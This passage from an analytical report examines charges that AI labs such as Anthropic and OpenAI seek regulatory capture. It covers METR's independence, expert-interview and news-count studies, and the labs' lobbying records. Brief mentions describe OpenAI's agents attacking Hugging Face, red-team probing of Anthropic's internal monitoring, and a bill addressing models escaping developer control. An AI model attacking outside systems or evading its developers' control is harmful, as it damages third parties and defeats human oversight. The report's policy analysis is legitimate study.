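The resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, added to the same suspicion. On 8 September he announced that he was leaving because the industry was "gambling with our lives". Erickson reported that the first three accounts to amplify him belonged to people whose groups had received money through a fund associated with Tallinn. Wilcox added that a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon the next day. These facts suggest that somebody prepared the publicity, but they don't show that Anthropic did. It would be odd for a company about to list its shares to promote a departing employee's claim that its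 industry is gambling with lives.

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, with five principles for legislation that included mandatory testing and a waiting period before new models could help build their successors. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had been coolly received outside Anthropic. Amodei wrote that the rules Anthropic had supported applied "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies".

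Sacks answered with his most specific accusation yet, in a post that Hot Air reproduces. He asked whether Amodei knew what his own lobbyists were doing, and wrote that Anthropic had circulated sample legislation in Congress defining a frontier model as one trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. By his figures, the real frontier was about 10^27, a hundred times higher, and even the California and New York laws started at 10^26.

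Performing 10^25 operations on rented chips costs roughly $14 million, compared with about $1.4 billion for 10^27. This assumes that each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, so 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours. These figures leave out salaries and failed experiments, but many well-funded start-ups could afford the first sum and almost none could afford the second.

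If Sacks described the draft correctly, it could cover companies far from the frontier, which is better evidence for the effect claim than anything in his earlier remarks. If the draft also has a revenue threshold, like the one California's law sets for its heaviest duties, it would spare a start-up that had spent $14 million on training. Without such a threshold, Amodei's assurance about frontier companies would be hard to defend.

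### Is METR independent of Anthropic?

Sacks also told the labs to stop pretending that METR was independent, because it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Four days earlier, on 14 September, the Substack author Bass (2026) had posted what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. He argued that Anthropic's rising share price enriches the foundations that pay for AI safety work. In his account, these foundations then fund both METR and groups that spread alarm about AI, so the alarm grows with the company and creates demand for evaluators like METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported that the post drew nearly 5 million views, but said Protos had not verified Bass's claims.

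Some of the alleged ties are real, and others don't survive a comparison with what the organizations have published:

- Bass wrote that METR was on Anthropic's payroll. METR denies taking money from any AI company, though it acknowledges that the labs give it a significant amount of free access to their models. That access is valuable, but it isn't a salary.
- Moskovitz confirms that his foundation holds Anthropic shares. Bass valued them at more than $7.7 billion. Protos explains that Forbes put the donated stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, and 0.8% of the company's $965 billion valuation in May comes to $7.7 billion. Bass's minimum is therefore really a maximum at that valuation.
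- Bass called Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, the overwhelming funder of the whole network. The American Conservative wrote that Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, partly funds METR. METR's list of supporters names neither organization, although it isn't complete and includes pooled funds that combine money from several donors. Open Philanthropy did recommend about $1.5 million in 2022 for the research center where METR began.
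- METR does name the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to it. Erickson says this fund directs the giving of Tallinn, the Anthropic investor. METR's own page therefore supports a connection to an Anthropic investor, though Bass concentrated on Moskovitz.
- Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. The family tie is real, but it connects Anthropic to METR only through Open Philanthropy's grants.
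- METR once accepted the possibility of donations from lab employees. Its founder, Barnes, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, wrote that the policy excluded senior decision-makers and limited such gifts to less than half of METR's funding. METR now says it cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier labs at all.
- Coefficient Giving has also given $3.7 million to the Tarbell Center, which trains and funds journalists who cover AI. According to Protos, Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025, but says that donors don't control its reporting.

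Moskovitz replied to Bass that he gets "no personal benefit" from the shares. This answers a charge of greed, but the conflict of interest remains because a foundation has more to give away when its shares rise. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that a large future increase in Coefficient Giving's funding depended on two stock-market listings. Stan also noted that Coefficient funds Redwood Research, which investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Bass was therefore right that money for AI safety depends partly on the success of AI companies.

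This dependence could corrupt METR's findings only if METR expected a harsh report to lower Anthropic's value and METR's funders to punish it for that. Bass offered no example of this happening. Some of the donors support AI safety because they fear the technology, and they might reward METR for a harsh report.

METR's record with Anthropic is mixed. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. More recently, thezvi noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR had questioned the methods in one of the company's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low. A captured evaluator could still publish minor criticisms to appear independent, so a better test of METR's independence would be whether it would report something that forced Anthropic to delay a profitable model.

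Anthropic's direct power over METR matters more than Moskovitz's shares. Anthropic chose METR, and no law required it to let anyone in. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. By 15 October, Anthropic had agreed to let six METR employees work in its offices and publish findings without its approval. Anthropic can demand narrowly defined redactions, but METR can object to them publicly. The six employees can't see customer data, privileged legal material or the models' architecture.

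Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wants its evaluators to own no shares in it and not to depend on it for money. Another of its evaluators, Accenture's AI business Faculty, may have trouble meeting that standard. The American Conservative says Anthropic will pay Accenture $1 billion over five years. That would average $200 million a year, less than half a percent of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. Accenture could survive losing the contract, but the unit whose staff assess Claude might not.

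### Critics who want stronger rules

Suspicion of Anthropic isn't limited to people who oppose regulation. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf had already dismissed Andreessen Horowitz's agenda for start-ups as self-serving. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he was nearly as skeptical of Amodei. He believed Amodei's fears were genuine but thought they came second to Anthropic's commercial ambitions, since Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the stock-market listing.

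Karpf noticed that Amodei wanted the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already conducted. Such a rule would cost Anthropic little and its competitors more. But a company that believed in a safety practice would also adopt it before asking others to, so early adoption doesn't show what Anthropic's motive was. Karpf's main conclusion was that the industry shouldn't design its own regulation even if its leaders mean well.

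Karpf had objections to embedded evaluators that didn't depend on donors or marriages. Banks tolerate government supervisors in their offices, he wrote, because the law requires it and regulators can impose heavy fines, but a voluntary evaluator has no such power. Pay creates another problem. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expected evaluators on a fifth of an Anthropic salary to apply for jobs there eventually. If funders with a stake in Anthropic matched the salaries, the evaluators would depend on those funders. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at its client Enron.

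Karpf also quoted the writer SE Gyges, who argued that METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR had said earlier, in a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it hadn't "audited" Claude and didn't claim to provide meaningful oversight. The access it gained in October 2026 is much greater, but Anthropic still granted it voluntarily.

Karpf overstated his case when he wrote that Amodei trusted the industry to regulate itself. The September essay called regulation of all American frontier labs the most effective way to slow down, and the November essay proposed that the government employ or license evaluators. Giving evaluators legal authority would meet part of Karpf's objection, since without it they may be too weak to restrain a lab. But it would also create the kind of regulatory body that Sacks expects Anthropic to capture, and a lab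 with influence over that body could use it to exclude competitors.

Karpf and Erickson disagree about much else, but both pointed to legal liability as an alternative. Karpf cited Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who suggested that the agency could use its existing powers to hold AI companies responsible for harm. Erickson argued that liability would grow with what a product does, whereas an audit is a fixed cost. But liability could still be a heavy burden for small publishers of open-weight models.

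Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, also criticized Anthropic, though his position is even further from Sacks's. According to thezvi, he objected that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. He also pointed to the company's enormous purchases of computing power and its decision to abandon earlier commitments to slow down if it couldn't assure safety. Amodei replied with a list of costly choices, such as delaying a model and refusing to sell to companies based in China, and said a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for any of them.

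Sacks complained that Anthropic's sample legislation would cover too many companies, while Calvin feared that its draft would do too little to restrain powerful companies, including Anthropic. If they were describing the same text, both could be right, because a law with a low threshold for coverage and a weak power to block dangerous models would burden start-ups with paperwork and still leave the largest labs free to release what they liked.

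## What do studies of industry influence on AI rules find?

Most of the experts interviewed by researchers about industry influence worried more that companies would obtain weak rules, or none, than that rules would shut out competitors. Their concerns were therefore closer to Calvin's than to Sacks's. But the research is new, and its main results come from one set of interviews and one count of news stories, neither of which measures how often AI companies have captured a policy.

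### Interviews with 17 experts

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes about American policy on general-purpose AI in January and February 2024. The interviewees worked or had worked in Congress (two interviews), universities and research organizations (five), American think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations (six), and European or British think tanks (four). The team contacted nobody then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models, so they weren't simply collecting the companies' own accounts. But the list of roles also includes no start-up founders or publishers of open-weight models, who would feel an entry barrier first.

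The interviewer began with open questions about what AI regulation should achieve and what companies wanted from it. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said regulation should prevent harm. They also named 13 other goals, such as innovation and privacy, but none came up in more than seven interviews. This makes it hard to meet Carpenter and Moss's first demand, a specific statement of the public interest.

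Experts who feared weak rules gave examples such as exemptions for particular companies, laws that let the industry regulate itself, and laws that moved duties from AI model developers to the businesses using their models. One European researcher pointed to attempts to weaken the European Union's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing threshold for its stricter rules. Andreessen or LeCun might have described the same changes as protecting small developers.

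Most interviewees didn't think companies had already captured US policy, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. But in early 2024 there was little policy to capture, because the United States, Britain and the European Union were not yet enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI.

### Two experts who doubted the entry-barrier story

Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy against their competitors, and two of them were skeptical. The published questions don't ask about competition, so the others' silence doesn't mean they rejected the idea. It does suggest that most of these specialists didn't think first of the accusation LeCun, Ng and Andreessen had made loudly a few months earlier.

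One of the skeptics, an executive at an American think tank, said that AI companies weren't trying to build regulatory moats because they hadn't yet commercialized their products successfully. That reason had weakened by the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic, for example, had plenty of business to protect.

The other skeptic, an economist, said that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". This argument still works at the frontier, where the $20 million safety rule from the earlier example would add less than 2% to the cost of a $1.4 billion training run. Anyone who could afford the run could afford the rule. But the same rule would more than double the costs of a start-up that had spent $14 million on training. The economist's point is therefore a good reply to critics of a rule that covers only the largest models,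 but not to critics of a rule with a low threshold.

Interviewees also disagreed about why companies sometimes ask for regulation. One thought that some companies sincerely put public safety first. Another said that sincere positions can be "accidentally or purposely co-opted" by people with more selfish goals, which is close to Yandle's theory. A third suggested that a large company may support a rule to look good while a competitor is behaving unpopularly. The former congressional staffer thought that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, which would spare them new spending while forcing competitors to match them. Karpf made much the same complaint about Anthropic in 2026. But if the practice is good, the public may want competitors to adopt it.

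### How companies influence policy

The interviewer then showed the experts a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most. Wei and colleagues counted the interviews in which experts called each channel important. The table probably affected the answers, because people recognize items on a list that they might not have thought of themselves.

Agenda-setting came up most often, in 15 interviews. It means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider before anyone drafts a law. Experts said companies told policymakers that regulation would make America lose its race with China, that safety and innovation were in conflict, and that open-source software drove economic growth. Some also worried that voluntary safety policies, such as Anthropic's, set a default that later laws would follow. In most of these examples, the influence favors weaker rules. But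 a British expert described companies holding workshops to tell policymakers which harms mattered, and a lab could use one to exaggerate the risk of extinction as easily as to play down other harms.

Advocacy, which includes lobbying, private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry organizations hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. They also report that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public. If so, a study of public statements alone would overestimate how much regulation the companies want.

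Experts in 10 interviews mentioned academic capture, in which companies influence the researchers whom policymakers consult. Companies fund university laboratories and supply the computing power that large experiments need. The former staffer pointed out that companies needn't pay anyone to change their mind, because they can support people who already agree with them. One researcher recalled asking a group of critics of corporate influence at an academic conference how many had ever been affiliated with Google DeepMind, and finding that a large percentage had. Some experts had similar doubts about private auditors of AI more than two years before the dispute over METR's independence from Anthropic.

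Nine interviews covered information management, such as OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Only four experts considered donations important at the time, though a fifth expected them to become important. One expert reported that many elected officials had read Horowitz's December 2023 announcement as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

The interviews reflect the time when they were held, as the counts for donations show. They took place before Andreessen Horowitz helped to launch Leading the Future, before California passed SB 53, and before Anthropic circulated legislation of its own. Wei and colleagues say they make no predictions about how influence will work once governments have real rules to enforce. They also didn't choose their interviewees at random, so "15 of 17" doesn't represent a percentage of all experts.

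### The safeguards they recommend

Wei and colleagues want governments and civil society to build enough technical expertise of their own that they don't have to rely on the companies'. Their other suggestions include:

- funding for academics, think tanks and auditors that doesn't come from industry, along with access to computing power;
- a role for people outside the industry before anyone has drafted a bill, since the first draft fixes much of what follows;
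- stricter conflict-of-interest reviews for officials who move to or from AI companies, by ethics staff who understand the industry;
- disclosure of lobbyists' meetings, and independent review of new regulations.

Most of the experts doubted that disclosure would be enough. One had attended dinners that stretched the legal limits on gifts as far as possible. Some of the safeguards also have drawbacks. A government that stops its staff from moving between industry and public office loses people who know the technology, and wider consultation can delay a law while AI continues to advance. Wei and colleagues call their suggestions preliminary. Most of them would help against any company that was misleading officials, whether it wanted stricter or looser rules.

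### A count of 100 news articles

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of capture in the news. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news reports, reviewed the literature on capture in AI and in industries such as tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals, and drew up a list of 27 mechanisms. They sorted these into five categories:

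- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying, donations and economic threats;
- conflicting involvement, such as officials who hold shares in a company they oversee;
- market influence, such as technical standards that a few dominant companies write for everyone;
- elusion of law, which includes ignoring a law, misinterpreting it or moving work to a country with weaker ones;
- influence on knowledge and public debate, such as sponsoring research or playing down harms.

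The list of mechanisms has no entry for seeking a rule in order to shut out rivals. A lab that did this would probably be counted under lobbying, as would a lab that lobbied to defeat the same rule. The list also has an entry for playing down AI's harms but none for exaggerating them, though a reader might put an inflated warning under "hyping technologies" or "speculative studies". The list is therefore poorly suited to testing what LeCun and Sacks alleged.

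The team applied the list to two sets of articles. They drew 25 at random from 100 articles about both regulation and capture that researchers had picked and shared in a private forum. For the other 75, they searched Google News for coverage of AI policy in the United States, the European Union and Britain during three periods between October 2023 and March 2025. These periods surrounded the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the European AI Act. The search produced 24,629 results. The team kept the 683 articles that came from Reuters, which an earlier study had rated as highly reliable, and had a relevant word in the title, such as "OpenAI", "antitrust" or "summit". They read the titles to narrow these to 181, then sampled 75.

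Two researchers read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and had no mechanism in common for the remaining 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. The final count was 249 instances, 170 of them from the Reuters articles. Eleven of the Reuters articles contained none.

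Disagreement like this is common when people interpret texts. Discussion can correct simple oversights, but the disagreement means another team might easily reach a different total. In one case, one researcher labelled a French AI company's partnership with a German defense start-up as economic coercion of the government. The other researcher disagreed, and the team tightened the definition and removed the label.

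### Which arguments dominated the coverage

Birhane and colleagues also recorded the arguments that people in the articles used to justify what the team considered capture. They found 11 types of argument across 49 articles. The most common, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of all the articles studied. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15%. Appeals to the national interest, such as the fear of falling behind in an AI race, came next, and appeals to competitiveness appeared in 12%.

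Nearly all of the 11 types are reasons to regulate less, to regulate later or to let companies regulate themselves, and none is a warning that AI is dangerous. This counts against the view that the industry relies mainly on fear, especially because the sample covers the weeks around the British summit, when LeCun and Ng were accusing the labs of spreading fear. But the team was looking for arguments that justify capture, and it regarded much deregulation as capture. A team that shared Andreessen's views might have read the same articles and put extinction warnings near the top of its list.

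### Why 249 instances don't show how common capture is

The number depends heavily on how the team chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the private forum but 3% of those from Reuters. Officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. People who study capture tend to share articles about it, and even the Reuters articles had to pass a filter that favored articles naming large technology companies.

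News coverage is also an uneven record of events. If four newspapers report one meeting between a minister and a chief executive, a count of articles can count it four times, and it misses any meetings that went unreported. The team removed duplicates, but they were still counting reports rather than events.

Many of the instances also aren't capture as Wei and colleagues define it, because no policy changed. Apart from attempts to influence public debate, the most frequent category was elusion of law, which includes alleged breaches of copyright, privacy, antitrust and labor law. In one example, a company told users to accept the processing of their personal data or pay. Such conduct may be illegal and harmful without influencing any legislator. Another of the 27 mechanisms is a government adopting the industry's framing. An official who says that regulation will hurt competitiveness might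 be repeating a lobbyist's claim or have reached that view alone, and a news story will rarely show which.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they don't try to measure the extent of capture, and that their results can't show whether any mechanism affected a regulation. They still ask policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. The taxonomy may help investigators decide what to look for, but the counts alone don't justify that degree of alarm.

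### Metcalf's case for worrying about strict rules

Thomas Metcalf defended a worry closer to Sacks's in "AI safety and regulatory capture", published in *AI & Society* in August 2025. According to the abstract, as reproduced on Longterm Wiki, he defines capture as powerful organizations using regulations "to unjustly enrich themselves". He argues that AI safety has enormous potential for such capture and that few people have examined the problem in detail.

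Metcalf starts from the fact that safety rules are popular with researchers, politicians and the public. Popularity doesn't protect a rule from capture, and might even hide it, since few people examine the details of a law whose purpose they like. He then argues that AI has features that make capture more likely. Dickinson cites him for three of them:

- The technology changes quickly, so regulators need constant help to keep their rules up to date, and the companies are the obvious people to ask.
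- The companies know much more about their models than regulators do, so officials struggle to check whether a proposed test is necessary or merely expensive.
- A few companies hold most of the money, computing power and expertise. They can afford to lobby, and a small group can organize more easily than a large one, as Olson argued.

Metcalf is mainly concerned about who captured safety rules would harm. In Longterm Wiki's summary, such rules could entrench incumbents, stifle competition and put unjust barriers in front of smaller developers. The barriers are unjust because a small developer loses its chance to compete without having made a worse or more dangerous product. The public also gets less choice and may get no extra safety.

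He also reviews proposals for preventing capture and, according to the same summary, finds them insufficient or underdeveloped. His premises suggest why remedies are difficult. A government can hire engineers to close the knowledge gap, but a frontier lab can pay them far more, and their knowledge will soon be out of date once they leave the lab. An advisory board could check the companies' claims, but many people qualified to sit on it will have worked for a lab or taken its funding. Public computing infrastructure would help outsiders test models, but it would have to keep growing to match the companies' spending.

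The premises are plausible, but they don't favor one direction of capture over the other. A company that knows more than its regulator can conceal a danger as easily as it can invent one. Concentrated wealth can fund campaigns against laws as well as for them. Rapid changes in technology can leave a regulator with rules that are too loose or rules that serve no purpose. Metcalf's definition does favor one direction, because a company that defeats a law hasn't used regulation to enrich itself, even if it grows richer as a result.

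The technology industry's lobbying record gives some reason to doubt that companies often seek strict rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that the industry has been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for regulatory moats in recent decades, and has more often taken advantage of existing regulations. The remark carries some weight because the paper argues against a central government regulator for AI, and a long record of moat-building would have helped its case. It doesn't refute Metcalf, though, because he is warning about what could happen, and a frontier lab might behave differently from an older technology company.

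### Why one word covers opposite outcomes

Most people who accuse AI labs of capture use the word in Stigler's sense. Scholars also apply it to the corrosive kind, because in both cases an industry shifts policy away from the public interest. *AI Policy for Whom?* (Ericson, Carli and colleagues, 2025) broadens the term further, proposing an openly anti-capitalist AI policy as a remedy for "capitalistic capture". On that view, even a rule that treated every company fairly might count as captured if it accommodated capitalist interests.

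Some of the confusion comes from disagreement about how dangerous AI is. People who think the danger is small see a demanding safety law as a burden without a benefit, and look for a company that gains from it. A mild law looks like a failure to people who think the danger is great, so they look for a company that weakened it. The two groups can agree on every fact about the lobbying and still disagree about who captured the policy.

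The accusation can also be useful to the industry. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of corporate accusers whose claims seem self-serving, including LeCun, Delangue and Andreessen. They also cite research on how talk of regulatory capture helped to legitimize the deregulation of Boston's ride-for-hire industry. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends equal skepticism towards companies that lobby for regulation and those that lobby against it. This is a sensible starting point, but the evidence may justify more suspicion of one group than the other.

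*The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) uses game theory to model a company that develops a general AI model and another that adapts it for a particular use. It finds that a badly designed minimum safety requirement can make the product less safe than no requirement. In an invented example, the developer would spend $8 million on safety and the adapter $2 million without a law. If a law made the adapter spend $4 million, the developer might rely on this and cut its own spending to $3 million, so the total would fall from $10 million to $7 million. The finding comes from a mathematical model, not from observing companies, but it gives a reason to worry when developers lobby to move duties onto their customers, as one of the experts in the 2024 interviews feared. Laufer and colleagues also find that better-designed rules can improve safety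 and leave both companies better off.

### How to tell which kind is happening

Besides applying Carpenter and Moss's general test, an investigator can look for traces that differ between the two kinds of capture.

| What to examine | If companies are capturing policy by strengthening rules | If companies are capturing policy by weakening rules |
|---|---|---|
| Changes they sought | Licenses, costly tests or wider coverage that add little safety | Exemptions, delays, fewer audits or duties moved to customers |
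| Private lobbying | They defend the burdens they endorsed in public | They try to remove burdens they endorsed in public |
| Who pays for the change | Mainly entrants and open-model developers | Mainly people whom the stronger rule would have protected |
| After the law passes | Fewer entrants, and more start-ups selling themselves to incumbents | Few inspections, frequent waivers and harms that the earlier draft would have prevented |

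None of these signs is conclusive on its own. New companies might stop appearing because training has become too expensive, and a regulator might inspect rarely because the legislature underfunded it. Comparing successive drafts of a bill with the dates and contents of lobbyists' submissions would be more informative, particularly if officials could explain why they accepted a change. The strongest evidence would be that, after a company intervened, officials dropped a provision they had planned to keep and had good public reasons for keeping, or added one they had not planned.

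Even the direction of a change to a rule can mislead an investigator who doesn't know how the rule would apply to the company. Suppose a bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a lab asks to raise the threshold to 10^27. If the lab's next model will use 5 × 10^26 operations, the change would exempt it. If the model will use 2 × 10^27, it would still be covered, and the change would exempt some of the lab's smaller competitors.

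## Does the labs' lobbying record fit the motive they are accused of?

Since a single request can serve opposite ends, testing the motive claim means looking at what a lab has done over several years. LeCun, Ng, Andreessen and Sacks all named the motive they suspected, but none of them compared it carefully with the alternatives. At least four explanations could account for an AI company that asks the government to regulate it, and each predicts somewhat different conduct:

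- The lab wants entry barriers. It should push for expensive requirements, low thresholds and wide coverage, and resist exemptions for small or open-source developers.
- The lab wants weak rules and supports regulation only for show. It should praise regulation in general, soften or oppose particular bills, and try to replace strict state laws with a mild federal one.
- The lab's leaders sincerely fear the technology. They should support rules that would cost their own company money, take some costly precautions before any law requires them, and have voiced similar fears before they had anything to sell.
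- The lab wants publicity. It should issue its most dramatic warnings when it needs investors or customers, and take little interest in the wording of bills.

All four explanations predict that a lab will publicly call for regulation, so the call is almost no evidence of motive. An action is evidence only if it is more likely under one explanation than another. Suppose 60% of sincere labs would accept an exemption for small companies, but only 20% of labs seeking entry barriers would. A lab's acceptance should then triple the odds that it is sincere rather than barrier-seeking. If 60% of both kinds would accept, perhaps because no bill could pass without the exemption, the odds shouldn't change. Nobody has measured these percentages for real labs, so any reading of their record involves judgment.

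### What OpenAI and Anthropic did

Two of the bills in this table come from California. SB 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, a milder bill on disclosure, became law a year later.

| Date | Lab | What it backed, opposed or spent |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | OpenAI | Argued that its general-purpose models shouldn't count as "high risk" under the EU's AI Act |
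| May 2023 | OpenAI | Asked the Senate for licenses above a capability threshold |
| August 2024 | OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047 |
| August 2024 | Anthropic | Judged that the benefits of an amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Proposed regulatory relief in exchange for cooperation with the federal government |
| May 2025 | OpenAI | Asked the Senate for regulation that "does not slow us down" |
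| June 2025 | Anthropic | Opposed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Endorsed SB 53 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Gave $20 million to Public First; dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate |
| January–June 2026 | Both | Spent $2.22 million (OpenAI) and $3.53 million (Anthropic) on federal lobbying |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Proposed federal rules for the largest developers only |
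| July–September 2026 | Both | Spent $1.53 million (OpenAI) and $2.11 million (Anthropic) on federal lobbying |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Called for mandatory national safety rules |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Circulated a draft federal bill that would override some state rules |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Delayed its next model by at least six weeks; asked Congress for mandatory testing |

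### Did either lab try to keep competitors out?

A wish for entry barriers could explain why Altman proposed licensing in 2023, although he wanted to spare small developers, but it doesn't explain OpenAI's earlier lobbying in Europe. Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (TIME, 2023) cites documents showing that the company lobbied to weaken the AI Act while publicly calling for stronger guardrails. A passage reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Lobbied the EU To Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) says that OpenAI repeatedly argued in 2022 against a "high risk" label for GPT-3 and the image generator Dall-E 2, which would have brought strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. According to Mezha's *OpenAI lobbied in the EU for the relaxation of regulation* (2023), several of OpenAI's proposed amendments reached the law's text.

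A lab that wanted to keep out competitors had a reason to accept that label, because smaller ones would have found the duties harder to meet. OpenAI was still fairly small in 2022 and may have changed its strategy once ChatGPT made it an incumbent, but it was already an incumbent when it opposed SB 1047 in August 2024.

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is stronger evidence against the entry-barrier explanation if the bill would have hurt smaller developers. The bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and its supporters said it would spare start-ups. If they were right, an incumbent would have paid for compliance and gained no protection, so even a lab that wanted barriers would have opposed it. Andreessen Horowitz said the bill would cripple start-ups and open models, in which case a lab that wanted barriers should have welcomed it. Critics who believe both that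 SB 1047 threatened small developers and that OpenAI wants to shut them out need to explain why OpenAI opposed the bill.

Anthropic's clearest statement about coverage also fits the entry-barrier explanation poorly. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the framework Anthropic published in June 2026, which would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. These limits would exempt the entrant in the earlier example, which had $40 million in revenue. If the October draft kept them, they would also make the threshold of 10^25 operations that Sacks objected to much less important. Baker Botts says the draft puts the framework's ideas into a bill, but attributes the financial limits only to the framework.

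The $1 billion limit would still cover a well-funded newcomer that had not yet sold anything, the kind of entrant most able to challenge Anthropic. But such a company could also train a dangerous model, so a lab sincerely concerned about safety would want it covered too.

Anthropic's support for export controls fits the entry-barrier explanation better. According to thezvi, Amodei asks Congress for three bills on chips, including the AI Overwatch Act, in his essay of 30 November. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) reports that Anthropic also lobbied on that bill's export controls over the summer. Restricting chips would hold back Chinese competitors, but the reason Amodei gives is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic's lobbying on chips is consistent with either motive, but neither would lead it to target American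 start-ups.

### OpenAI's changing position

OpenAI's record fits the weak-rules explanation better than the entry-barrier one. In March 2025 the company proposed regulatory relief in return for working with the government (Exame, *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA*, 2026). Two months later Altman returned to the Senate for the first time since 2023. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, noted that his earlier testimony had mentioned AI safety dozens of times, while the new testimony had a "notable absence" of such references. He now wanted "sensible regulation" that would let American companies stay ahead of China.

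The reversal was only partial. Altman had asked for licenses on future systems, not on the models OpenAI was selling, so he could consistently oppose a "high risk" label for GPT-3. The 2025 hearing was also about competition with China, and Goldman acknowledges that this shaped what Altman said. But models had become much more capable by then, so if Altman had wanted licenses because he feared more powerful systems, he would probably have pressed harder for them.

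In September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. It may have learned from the accident, or it may have expected Congress to act and preferred a mild national law to many state ones. OpenAI's president had meanwhile paid for campaigns against supporters of strict regulation, though in a personal capacity. One test of the company's motive is whether it supports a particular bill that would let the government block its models.

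### How far Anthropic's lobbying matched its essays

Anthropic's positions have been more favorable to regulation, but it too has asked for weaker provisions. In July 2024 it urged California to amend SB 1047 by removing a new state agency and the power to punish developers before any harm occurred. Legislators made some of the changes, and Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. His letter helped a bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed, when a lab that only wanted to appear supportive could have stayed silent.

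In June 2025 Amodei opposed a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. He called it "far too blunt an instrument", according to the article *In 10 years, all bets are off*, and asked for a federal transparency standard for frontier developers instead. Anthropic then endorsed SB 53. Both decisions count against the explanation that the company wants weak rules, since a lab with that aim would normally welcome a freeze on state laws.

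The draft bill of October 2026 is the strongest evidence for it. As recently as that summer, Amodei had wanted a federal agency with power to block a model's release from its first day of operation, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* relays Politico's account of the draft, which set much narrower conditions:

- The government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable, imminent disaster that would kill or severely injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.
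- The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for an order, and no other agency could halt a model independently.
- Labs could pay their own auditors, provided that the payment didn't depend on the result.

The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and the reporting of serious incidents. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* contrasts this with Anthropic's June statement that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Anthropic could argue that its draft was the strong federal law, but a government that had to wait until a disaster was imminent, and then persuade a judge, would often act too late.

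Anthropic may have had another reason to want a judge involved. The Pentagon had banned it in February 2026, and in June the Trump administration had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Requiring a court order would protect the company from an administration that disliked it. This motive is self-interested, but it has little to do with shutting out competitors, and a company that sincerely feared AI might also fear arbitrary treatment by the government.

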